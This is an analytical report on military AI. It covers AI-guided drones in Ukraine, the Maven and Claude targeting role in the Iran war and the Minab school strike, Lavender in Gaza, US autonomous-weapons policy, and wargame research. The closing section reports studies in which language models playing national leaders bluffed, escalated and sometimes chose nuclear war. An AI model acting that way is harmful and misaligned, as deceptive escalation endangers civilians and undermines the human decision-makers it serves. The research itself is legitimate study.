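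The number of AI-guided drones has grown more slowly than the government hoped. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it contracted that year. Bondar estimated in Breaking Defense (2025) that the government wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. It probably fell well short, because The New York Times found at the end of that year that drones under full human control were still far more abundant. By then NORDA, one of many suppliers, had supplied more than 50,000 modules, enough for about 1 per cent of the 4.5 million FPV drones that Ukrainian companies were making each year, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

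Growth seems to have sped up in 2026. The Ministry of Defence says successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since January, but it didn't give the January figure in its announcement.

Much less is public about Russian drones. Russia tried similar guidance on its Lancet drone but had apparently abandoned it by early 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025). Investigators from Conflict Armament Research have since found AI-enhanced systems in downed Russian drones. Russian specialists also took apart a damaged Bumblebee and predicted that its technology would be effective despite its limitations. No hit rates for Russian guidance seem to be available, so the case for a military advantage rests almost entirely on Ukrainian and manufacturers' figures.

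### What the software can recognise

Almost all of this autonomy comes from small vision models, not language models. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that specific, predictable tasks such as homing or image recognition need little processing power or memory, so the models fit on cheap hardware. Scout AI's commander gave Fury an order in plain language, but nobody gives a Bumblebee orders that way.

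Pixel lock can follow an object without identifying it. During a NORDA test, the pilot turned his drone around and the cursor briefly marked the van he was sitting in as a possible target. Target recognition also labels what the camera sees. According to Bondar, ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, can distinguish infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. However, a correct label is not always enough to decide whether to attack, because a minivan full of soldiers looks much like one full of children.

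Bondar reports that software can spot some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. The enemy then changes its methods, so developers have to keep retraining their models on new footage. NORDA's test had none of these difficulties. The drone chased a single slow car in daylight, with no power lines or branches in the way. Many AI-enhanced drones also have short battery lives, which leaves little time to search for a target or check it.

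### Attacks in which nobody chose the target

The most famous claim of an autonomous killing comes from Libya, not Ukraine. In 2020, Turkish-backed forces of the Tripoli government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that the troops were hunted down by remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".

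That sentence describes what the weapons had been set up to do. The panel did not identify a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or attribute any death to the drone. An article from The Verge, included in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), takes the report's phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops. In the report, the phrase follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems and more naturally refers to them. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (2021) that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times but denied that they selected targets with AI. Those sources had an interest in denying it, but the panel was investigating breaches of an arms embargo and only had to show that the drones were in Libya. The evidence shows that they were there, but not whether one ever killed somebody whom no person had picked.

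The Ukrainian developer's claim that ten drones attacked Russian soldiers after losing their link is more specific, but it rests on his word. Without flight logs or video from the drones, an outsider can't tell whether the software found the soldiers or followed a target that a pilot had already marked.

The Hornet provides better evidence. This fixed-wing attack drone comes from Schmidt's company Perennial Autonomy and costs about $6,000, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct each one onto a military target when it finds one (Teslova 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). A defence source told Janes that Ukraine used more than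 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). If only one in twenty had found its own target, that would be more than 500 attacks.

None of these sources says how often a person confirmed what the Hornet had found. The Ministry of Defence insists that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". This may be compatible with Brown's description, if the human decision is to send the drone to a road that Russian convoys use and the software then chooses which lorry to hit. Attacks of this kind have probably happened in Ukraine, perhaps often, but no public source documents a particular one well enough to confirm it.

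### One function at a time

The Fourth Law has a five-step plan for full autonomy that begins with terminal guidance and then adds automatic bomb release, target recognition, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. Each step solves a problem that pilots already have, and a customer can buy one without committing to the next. The government encourages this step-by-step approach through a grant competition, announced in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Up to UAH 100 million for breakthrough AI solutions* (2025), which invited bids for guidance modules as well as autonomous drones. Individual units decide when to use the guidance on a mission, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026).

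So Ukraine did not decide at any one point to remove human control of its drones, and it is unclear when a rule against doing so would have applied. Bondar found in 2025 that Ukrainian law did not define autonomous weapons.

For the second premise, this means that the advantage is real but varies by function. Letting software finish an attack on a marked target helps wherever there is jamming, and the evidence for this is good, although the exact hit rates are unreliable. Letting software choose the target adds little when a pilot can see it from two kilometres away. It adds much more against a convoy 150 kilometres behind the front, where the radio link may be gone and nobody could have entered the lorries' position before launch. Mistakes are also hardest to catch there. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own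 could threaten friendly troops or civilians, and expects armies to keep the operator for at least the medium term.

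## Target selection with the Maven system in the Iran war

In Ukraine, drone software mostly runs in the last minutes of an attack, after someone has decided where to send the drone. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used software much earlier, to sort intelligence, propose targets and match them with weapons. People approved the strikes, including one on the first day that hit a primary school.

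### What the software does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones and satellites were recording far more than its analysts could watch. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. Officers now use the Maven Smart System, which is essentially a map on a screen. According to CSIS, the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Image-recognition software searches drone and satellite pictures and draws a yellow box around anything that might be a target. A user can select a box, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving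 detections between them by hand.

Language models came later, through Palantir's agreement with Anthropic in November 2024. They let a user ask questions about uploaded documents, set up an assistant that uses a unit's own data, or build a small program without writing code. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced image recognisers for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, the two would make targeting fifty times faster, but nobody seems to have published the measurements behind either number.

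### What it did in Iran

In a March video, available with a transcript on Dailymotion, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, and that some processes that had taken hours or days now took seconds. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools, but other senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

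The Washington Post went further, according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya. The Post reported that Maven and Claude suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One of the newspaper's sources said that using them together had turned weeks of planning into "real-time operations".

Nearly every account repeats that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but sources differ on what the AI did. CSIS writes that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, while The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000. The firmest official number comes from a White House count from 8 April, cited by Arms Control Association, of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, and an opening day with three times as many is quite plausible. Claude is much less likely to have come up with all the targets,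 because American databases had listed some of them, including the site in Minab, as military facilities for years. Defense One (2026) also warns against overstating the role of Claude, which is only one part of Maven.

Even in the cautious version, a language model took part in lethal action, which satisfies the first reading of the claim. Bloomberg reports that American forces used Anthropic's tools in the Iran operations, although the company was by then openly disputing its terms of use with the Pentagon. The war began less than a year and a half after Palantir's announcement. The published figures do not show how much difference the model made.

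### Eighty-six seconds

Cooper said in the March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that they would also decide what not to shoot and when. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April he said humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. In June the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". No public evidence contradicts these statements, but they leave open how much the humans decided.

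A single reviewer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If twenty reviewers, the size of the Army team that used Maven in exercises, divided the targets among themselves, each would have about 29 minutes per target working the full 24 hours, or less than ten minutes working an eight-hour shift.

These calculations assume that all the reviewing happened on the day of the strikes, which is almost certainly wrong, because staff prepare files on fixed targets, such as bases, long before a war. If the same twenty people had spent one ordinary working week on final checks, they would have had 48 minutes per target. The calculations also assume that one person looks at each target once. Lawyers, weapons specialists and commanders may all look at it, which adds scrutiny but takes more hours. Several targets may also lie inside one base, so a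 reviewer can check them together. CENTCOM has not published the number of reviewers or the hours they worked, so 86 seconds is not an estimate of the actual review time.

Even so, there is some evidence that time was short. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that officials told Bloomberg that in the last days of February the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets.

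### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, on land that had once belonged to the base. On 28 February, while the school was in session, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit its compound.

Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike differ. The most detailed is from Minab's prosecutor, who in April gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, gives the same total, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175, according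 to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182.

On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and that CENTCOM officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. NDTV, citing later reporting by Bloomberg, says that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and that a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In June The New York Times reported that targeting staff had used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school.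 This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, unless the staff's imagery was older than reported or too coarse to show a playground.

Senior commanders also bypassed database warnings that intelligence about possible targets was badly out of date, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war. An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted findings in April, and CENTCOM held on to them. A US official told CNN that the delay was because CENTCOM needed to examine failures that went back years.

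A Bloomberg investigation reported in September that Pentagon investigators blamed the school strike on flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI. In October, senior Pentagon officials were planning to hold the investigators' report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, although the Pentagon's official position was that it was still under way. Separately, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd, though its finding is not binding.

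The officials used "over-reliance on AI" to mean that some CENTCOM staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, not that a model picked the school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported as early as March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign attributed the error to humans. An out-of-date label, a note in the wrong system and a warning that nobody acted on could have led to the strike without any AI. It is not publicly known whether Maven ranked this target, or whether Claude handled any part of its file. Nobody has shown that a language model caused the strike, but a contribution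 from one can't be ruled out until the Pentagon publishes its report.

The two main leaks also differ, with Bloomberg's sources describing staff who trusted the software too much and CNN's describing commanders who ignored its warnings. Both could be true if people assumed that Maven would catch anything serious and so dismissed routine alerts about old data.

More time for each target might not have helped, because a reviewer who had only the database entry and an old image could have looked at them for an hour without finding a school. Livingstone (2026) notes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so a reviewer with a web browser might have found it in a few minutes.

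### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Reports on Israel's targeting in Gaza contain the kind of figures that CENTCOM has not released, although the figures come from anonymous officers. The Israeli military has used several machine-learning systems there, including the Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Neither appears to be a language model. According to Arab News, analysts using such tools went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day.

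The best-known account of Lavender is a 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said that Lavender marked up to 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that the army approved it for wide use after a sample check showed it was right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

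If the sample was representative, the software had wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people as militants, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. At 20 seconds per person, one reviewer could have approved the list in about five working weeks. The check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had inherited a militant's phone.

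The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about both what the software is and what the analysts did. A log of how long each analyst kept each file open would do much to settle the dispute, but the military has not published one.

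### Whether a reviewer would notice

An officer who spends 20 seconds on a file is relying almost completely on the software, and people do this even when they have more time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a person or an algorithm. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to trust it too much. Those with the least experience were slightly wary, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the result may not apply to trained officers. The Brennan Center warns that weapons operators may share the bias, but this is not an experimental result.

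Maven's image recognition was not accurate enough to deserve that trust when the Pentagon's figures became public in 2024. According to Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, but better software can make it harder for a reviewer to stay alert. A reviewer soon learns to check the proposals if 40 per cent of them are wrong, but gets used to agreeing if only 2 per cent are.

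Several targeting experts, however, told Bloomberg they hoped more software could prevent mistakes like the one in Minab. An automated check could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. After the strike came to light, Palantir built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, according to a source quoted in Hindustan Times. A language model is well suited to this job because it could read the database entry, the analysts' remarks from 2019 and the school's website, and report that they disagree. If somebody had connected the systems, such a check would quite likely have caught the error. A commander would still have had to be willing to act on the result, and in February the commanders reportedly went ahead despite warnings.

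Supporters of these tools also tend to count errors per strike, but the number of civilians killed also depends on the number of strikes. If software halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but lets an air force strike ten times as many targets, the air force will hit five times as many wrong places. That might still be the better outcome if the extra strikes ended the war sooner, but they don't seem to have done so in Iran. Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few oil tankers were getting through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven very probably helped American forces hit more targets, but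 what they gained from this is much less clear, which weakens the second premise of the argument for inevitability, that the technology brings a military advantage.

Approval can become nominal even when everyone follows the rules. Reviewers may know only what the software displays, have no time to look elsewhere, or expect trouble for holding up the list. An army could gauge the problem by measuring how often its reviewers reject proposals and whether they reject the right ones. Airports already test baggage screeners by projecting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. In exercises, a targeting staff could similarly add a few schools and clinics with out-of-date military labels to the queue. If the reviewers approved most of them, the software would in effect be selecting the targets. If a language model were proposing those targets, this would come very close to the second reading,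 even though a person had approved every strike.

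## United States rules and timetables for autonomous weapons

American policy does not forbid weapons that choose their own targets without even nominal human approval. The main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, sets out who must approve them and how to test them, but prohibits no class of weapon. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Because the directive is an internal policy rather than a law, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

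### What counts as autonomous

The directive uses the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, and applies it even to weapons that a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks in general, or all tanks of one model, do not.

By this test, a Ukrainian drone with pixel lock is semi-autonomous, because the pilot chooses the vehicle and the software only steers. A Hornet that flies to a road and picks its own lorry is autonomous. Scout AI's blue truck is a harder case, because the commander selected it only in words. The directive leaves open whether describing a target counts as selecting it, and language models will make orders given as descriptions common.

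The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover Maven, which is a map on a screen. Even when software that suggests targets to an operator is built into a weapon, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. That would bring the rules closer to where language models are already used. The directive also leaves out cyber weapons and mines, including the 1979 sea mine that Hammes counts as America's first autonomous weapon.

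### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the policy never required a human in the loop, and the 2023 version doesn't either. Pentagon officials who promise that a human is always in the loop are describing a practice that the directive lets them change.

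A commander could exercise judgment hours before an attack, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. The directive then requires the weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator, and a drone that has lost its radio link would have to stop because it can't ask.

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is. There is a case for some flexibility, since a ship's defence gun needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But without a definition, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a weapon had failed the standard.

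### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that operators can readily switch its functions off. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

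The most important exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. Phalanx is therefore exempt, but a sentry gun that fires at people would need the review. Experiments don't count as putting a weapon into use, so the Pentagon could film Swarm Forge without the second approval.

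The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Other parts of the directive still require the weapon to be tested and examined by lawyers.

It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the department had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. Even if no weapon has ever been reviewed, outsiders can't tell whether the review deterred people from proposing such weapons or nobody wanted to build one anyway.

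The 2023 revision may have weakened any deterrent. One person interviewed by Breaking Defense thought it made approval easier by removing ambiguity about the requirements a weapon must meet. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change".

### Testing a weapon that runs on a language model

The testing requirements may slow the use of language models in weapons more than the senior review does. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour nobody anticipated. After a software change, they must check that the safety features still work and identify any new "operating states", such as searching, tracking or attacking. Each new state needs its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require retesting the whole system.

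This procedure suits Phalanx but not a language model, because nobody can list all of the model's states. Under the department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, AI should also have "explicit, well-defined uses", but language models are attractive because their uses are open-ended. A contractor could get around this by restricting the model to a short list of permitted commands and testing those, but the model would lose much of its flexibility.

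Updates make the problem worse. In a hypothetical case where a supplier releases a better model every four months and a thorough retest takes six, the army has to skip versions, use old ones or test less. The White House is pushing for newer models. In June it ordered the department to close the gap between the models the public can use and those the department's staff can use.

It is unclear how seriously the Pentagon takes these duties. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring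 their system after deployment. The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures are harder to discount. The office that helps teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

The department can also speed up approval without changing the directive. On 28 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should now finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who rejects a request has to sign an explanation. These rules are sensible for a base under drone attack, but they also make refusing a request more work than approving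 it.

### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised manual on how the armed forces choose targets, but did not announce it. Bloomberg, which reviewed the document in June, reports that a new chapter on the future describes a future shift from systems in which a human starts each action (a human in the loop) to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (a human on the loop). The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

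The manual authorises no weapon, and "may require" is not a decision. It warns the armed forces against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. It describes relying exclusively on AI as a serious moral and legal dilemma that calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. An appendix cautions that automation is no replacement for human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use.

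The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", wording that lets the department decide which decisions are critical. The reply is about current practice, so it does not contradict the chapter, which is about the future. The directive would not prevent that future, since it already allows a weapon that attacks under human supervision, after a senior review or under an exemption.

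President Trump then ordered a revision of the directive itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and requires a further review every year. The new version must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and fit a policy of faster adoption. The order does not mention appropriate levels of human judgment. Respect for the chain of command is a different standard, because a general who sends a swarm to destroy any tank in a valley has met it even if no person chooses the individual targets.

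According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, a law firm's summary, the update could radically change the American approach. The memorandum is not purely permissive, since it also orders standard methods for testing AI within 120 days and asks for plans for a test range. It also seeks to ensure that no supplier can disable a system that American forces depend on, an issue in the government's dispute with Anthropic.

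By early December, three months after the deadline, no revised directive seems to have appeared in public. It may be late, or it may exist but be unpublished, since the April manual went unreported for about two months and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules.

### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer. The last new command of this rank was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Owen West, a former energy trader and Marine, runs the project to set up the new command. Vincent (2026) reported West's timetable on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The official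 dates below include that timetable and the White House's deadline for the directive.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | A revised Directive 3000.09 |
| 4 December 2026 | Instructions to the armed forces on the new command and on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Talks with Congress about the command's powers, including its power to buy equipment |
| 7 January 2027 | The Pentagon's choice of commander, for the president |
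| 1 October 2027 | Initial operational capability |

Congress must authorise a new combatant command by law. West's memo notes that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. The command could then probably open on time in a weaker form.

These deadlines cover people and powers but not money, which the Pentagon had begun requesting before the command existed. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, over a hundred times the prize for commanding swarms by voice. Most of that would buy unmanned vehicles, and many such vehicles still have a person at the controls. The command's remit is equally broad, and a large fleet of remotely piloted drones would satisfy it even if no weapon chose its own target.

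West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, want "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. A combat record is better evidence than a promotional video, but the directive calls for realistic tests before a weapon enters service. If combat becomes the test, failures will endanger civilians and friendly troops nearby. West and Strasiser's letter explaining the plan gives no date for the start of operational testing.

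### The case for adoption

The most persuasive argument for autonomous weapons is defence against many attackers at once. Suppose sixty drones approach a base at 50 metres per second and the defenders first see them three kilometres away. In the minute before they arrive, an operator who needs five seconds to approve each shot can approve only twelve. One approval could cover all sixty drones if they flew in a single formation, because the directive lets an operator select a particular formation as a target. Covering them with one approval would be much harder if they came from several directions, mixed with friendly aircraft.

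This argument supports the kind of defensive weapons that the directive already exempts from senior review. It is much weaker for attacks on targets that will still be there the next day, such as the naval base in Minab.

Another common argument for autonomous weapons is that they spare soldiers. The Straits Times, in a Reuters report, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and notes that they reduce the danger to pilots and aircrews. People still fly most of those drones by remote control, so the figure supports the use of drones more than it supports autonomy. Autonomy helps further where jamming would force a crew to move closer to the enemy, or where an army has more drones than trained pilots. Hegseth's argument is largely about quantity. He said that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread precise, low-cost strikes, and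 that the United States now needs "both quality and quantity".

Some commanders are more cautious. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### What is known about China

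American officials most often justify haste by pointing to rivals. In the June memorandum, the White House claims that competitors use AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples. The Chinese military publishes little about what it has in service, so most of the public evidence comes from research papers and procurement notices.

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at an institute of the Chinese military, had adapted Meta's open-weight model Llama into a tool called ChatBIT, although Meta's licence forbade military use. They intended it for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. In October 2025 Reuters described a military vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support work by itself. The research paper on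 ChatBIT and the launch of the vehicle show interest and some technical ability, but they don't show that either system has been used in combat.

If the Chinese military starts using such tools, it will satisfy the first reading of the claim, as American forces already did in Iran. Neither report shows a Chinese language model choosing targets and attacking them without approval. The evidence therefore gives the United States a reason to use language models for intelligence and planning, but a much weaker reason to stop requiring approval for each target. Classified evidence, which outsiders cannot assess, may be stronger.

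### Britain and NATO

British officials who want to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets make the same argument about adversaries. Britain is still considering the change, and other NATO countries are debating whether to relax similar constraints, according to Semafor's June summary of a Financial Times report.

The change in Britain may also be smaller than it sounds. The government's 2022 policy on AI in defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Limits set beforehand can count as involvement, as can supervision during the attack, so the policy already allows a British weapon to choose among targets inside those limits. Dropping the stricter practice would still matter, because officers follow working rules more closely than policy statements, and because a government that relaxes its own rule is poorly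 placed to ask other governments to adopt one.

### What Congress requires

Congress has mostly asked for information about conventional autonomous weapons and has not restricted them. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon revised the directive by the September deadline, it should have told the committees by early October, even if it did not tell the public.

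These reporting duties could be a mild restraint. Officials who expect to explain a decision to a committee may take more care over it, and members who dislike the explanation can attach conditions to the next budget. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) shows that at least one member took an interest within days of the memorandum. But the duties do not stop a weapon from entering service, and the department can classify much of what it reports.

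The Pentagon wants Congress to authorise the new command, which gives lawmakers more leverage. They usually authorise commands in the annual defence bill, and could make their consent conditional on, for example, turning the senior review into a legal requirement. A future defence secretary could then no longer remove the review with a memo. Congress's leverage is limited, however, because the Pentagon could delegate existing powers instead.

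### Forecasts of timing

Few of the predictions about when these weapons will arrive are specific enough to be proved clearly wrong. Researchers who signed the 2015 open letter said that deployment of autonomous weapons was feasible "within years, not decades". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. If "decades" means at least twenty years, nobody can refute the statement before 2035. Even then, a lack of deployed weapons would not prove that deployment had been infeasible. The Hornet is close to the example, but it is a fixed-wing aircraft, and public reports mostly describe its use against vehicles.

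It is much easier to check whether Autonomous Warfare Command opens on 1 October 2027, but the Pentagon itself decides when a headquarters has reached initial capability. The Pentagon could meet the date without any new autonomous weapons in service, or miss it because of a dispute with Congress while an existing command in the Pacific received such weapons first.

A sound forecast would need an event that outsiders can confirm. Forecasters could estimate the chance that, before 2030, a government or investigators with access to the weapon's logs will confirm that the weapon attacked a target that a language model chose and no person had approved. The outcome would still depend on disclosure as well as use, as the unsettled case of the Kargu-2 in Libya illustrates, so someone who expected such an attack by 2028 could still reasonably bet against public confirmation by 2030.

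## Experiments that give language models military decisions

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires testers to look for unanticipated behaviour in weapons. Little of the Pentagon's own testing of language models seems to be public, but since 2024 outside researchers have had models play a national leader, a targeting planner or an image analyst and tallied their choices. Most of the results seem unfavourable to the models. If armies take these results seriously, unreliability could be one of the things that delay adoption.

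### Leaders in invented crises

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations in a wargame. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and in rare cases these races ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are several generations old, so the study now matters mainly because it started a line of research.

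In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public declaration, which could be a bluff, and a private action. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to all-out nuclear war.

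The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each nuclear step.

| Model | Nuclear alerts and posturing | Use of battlefield nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

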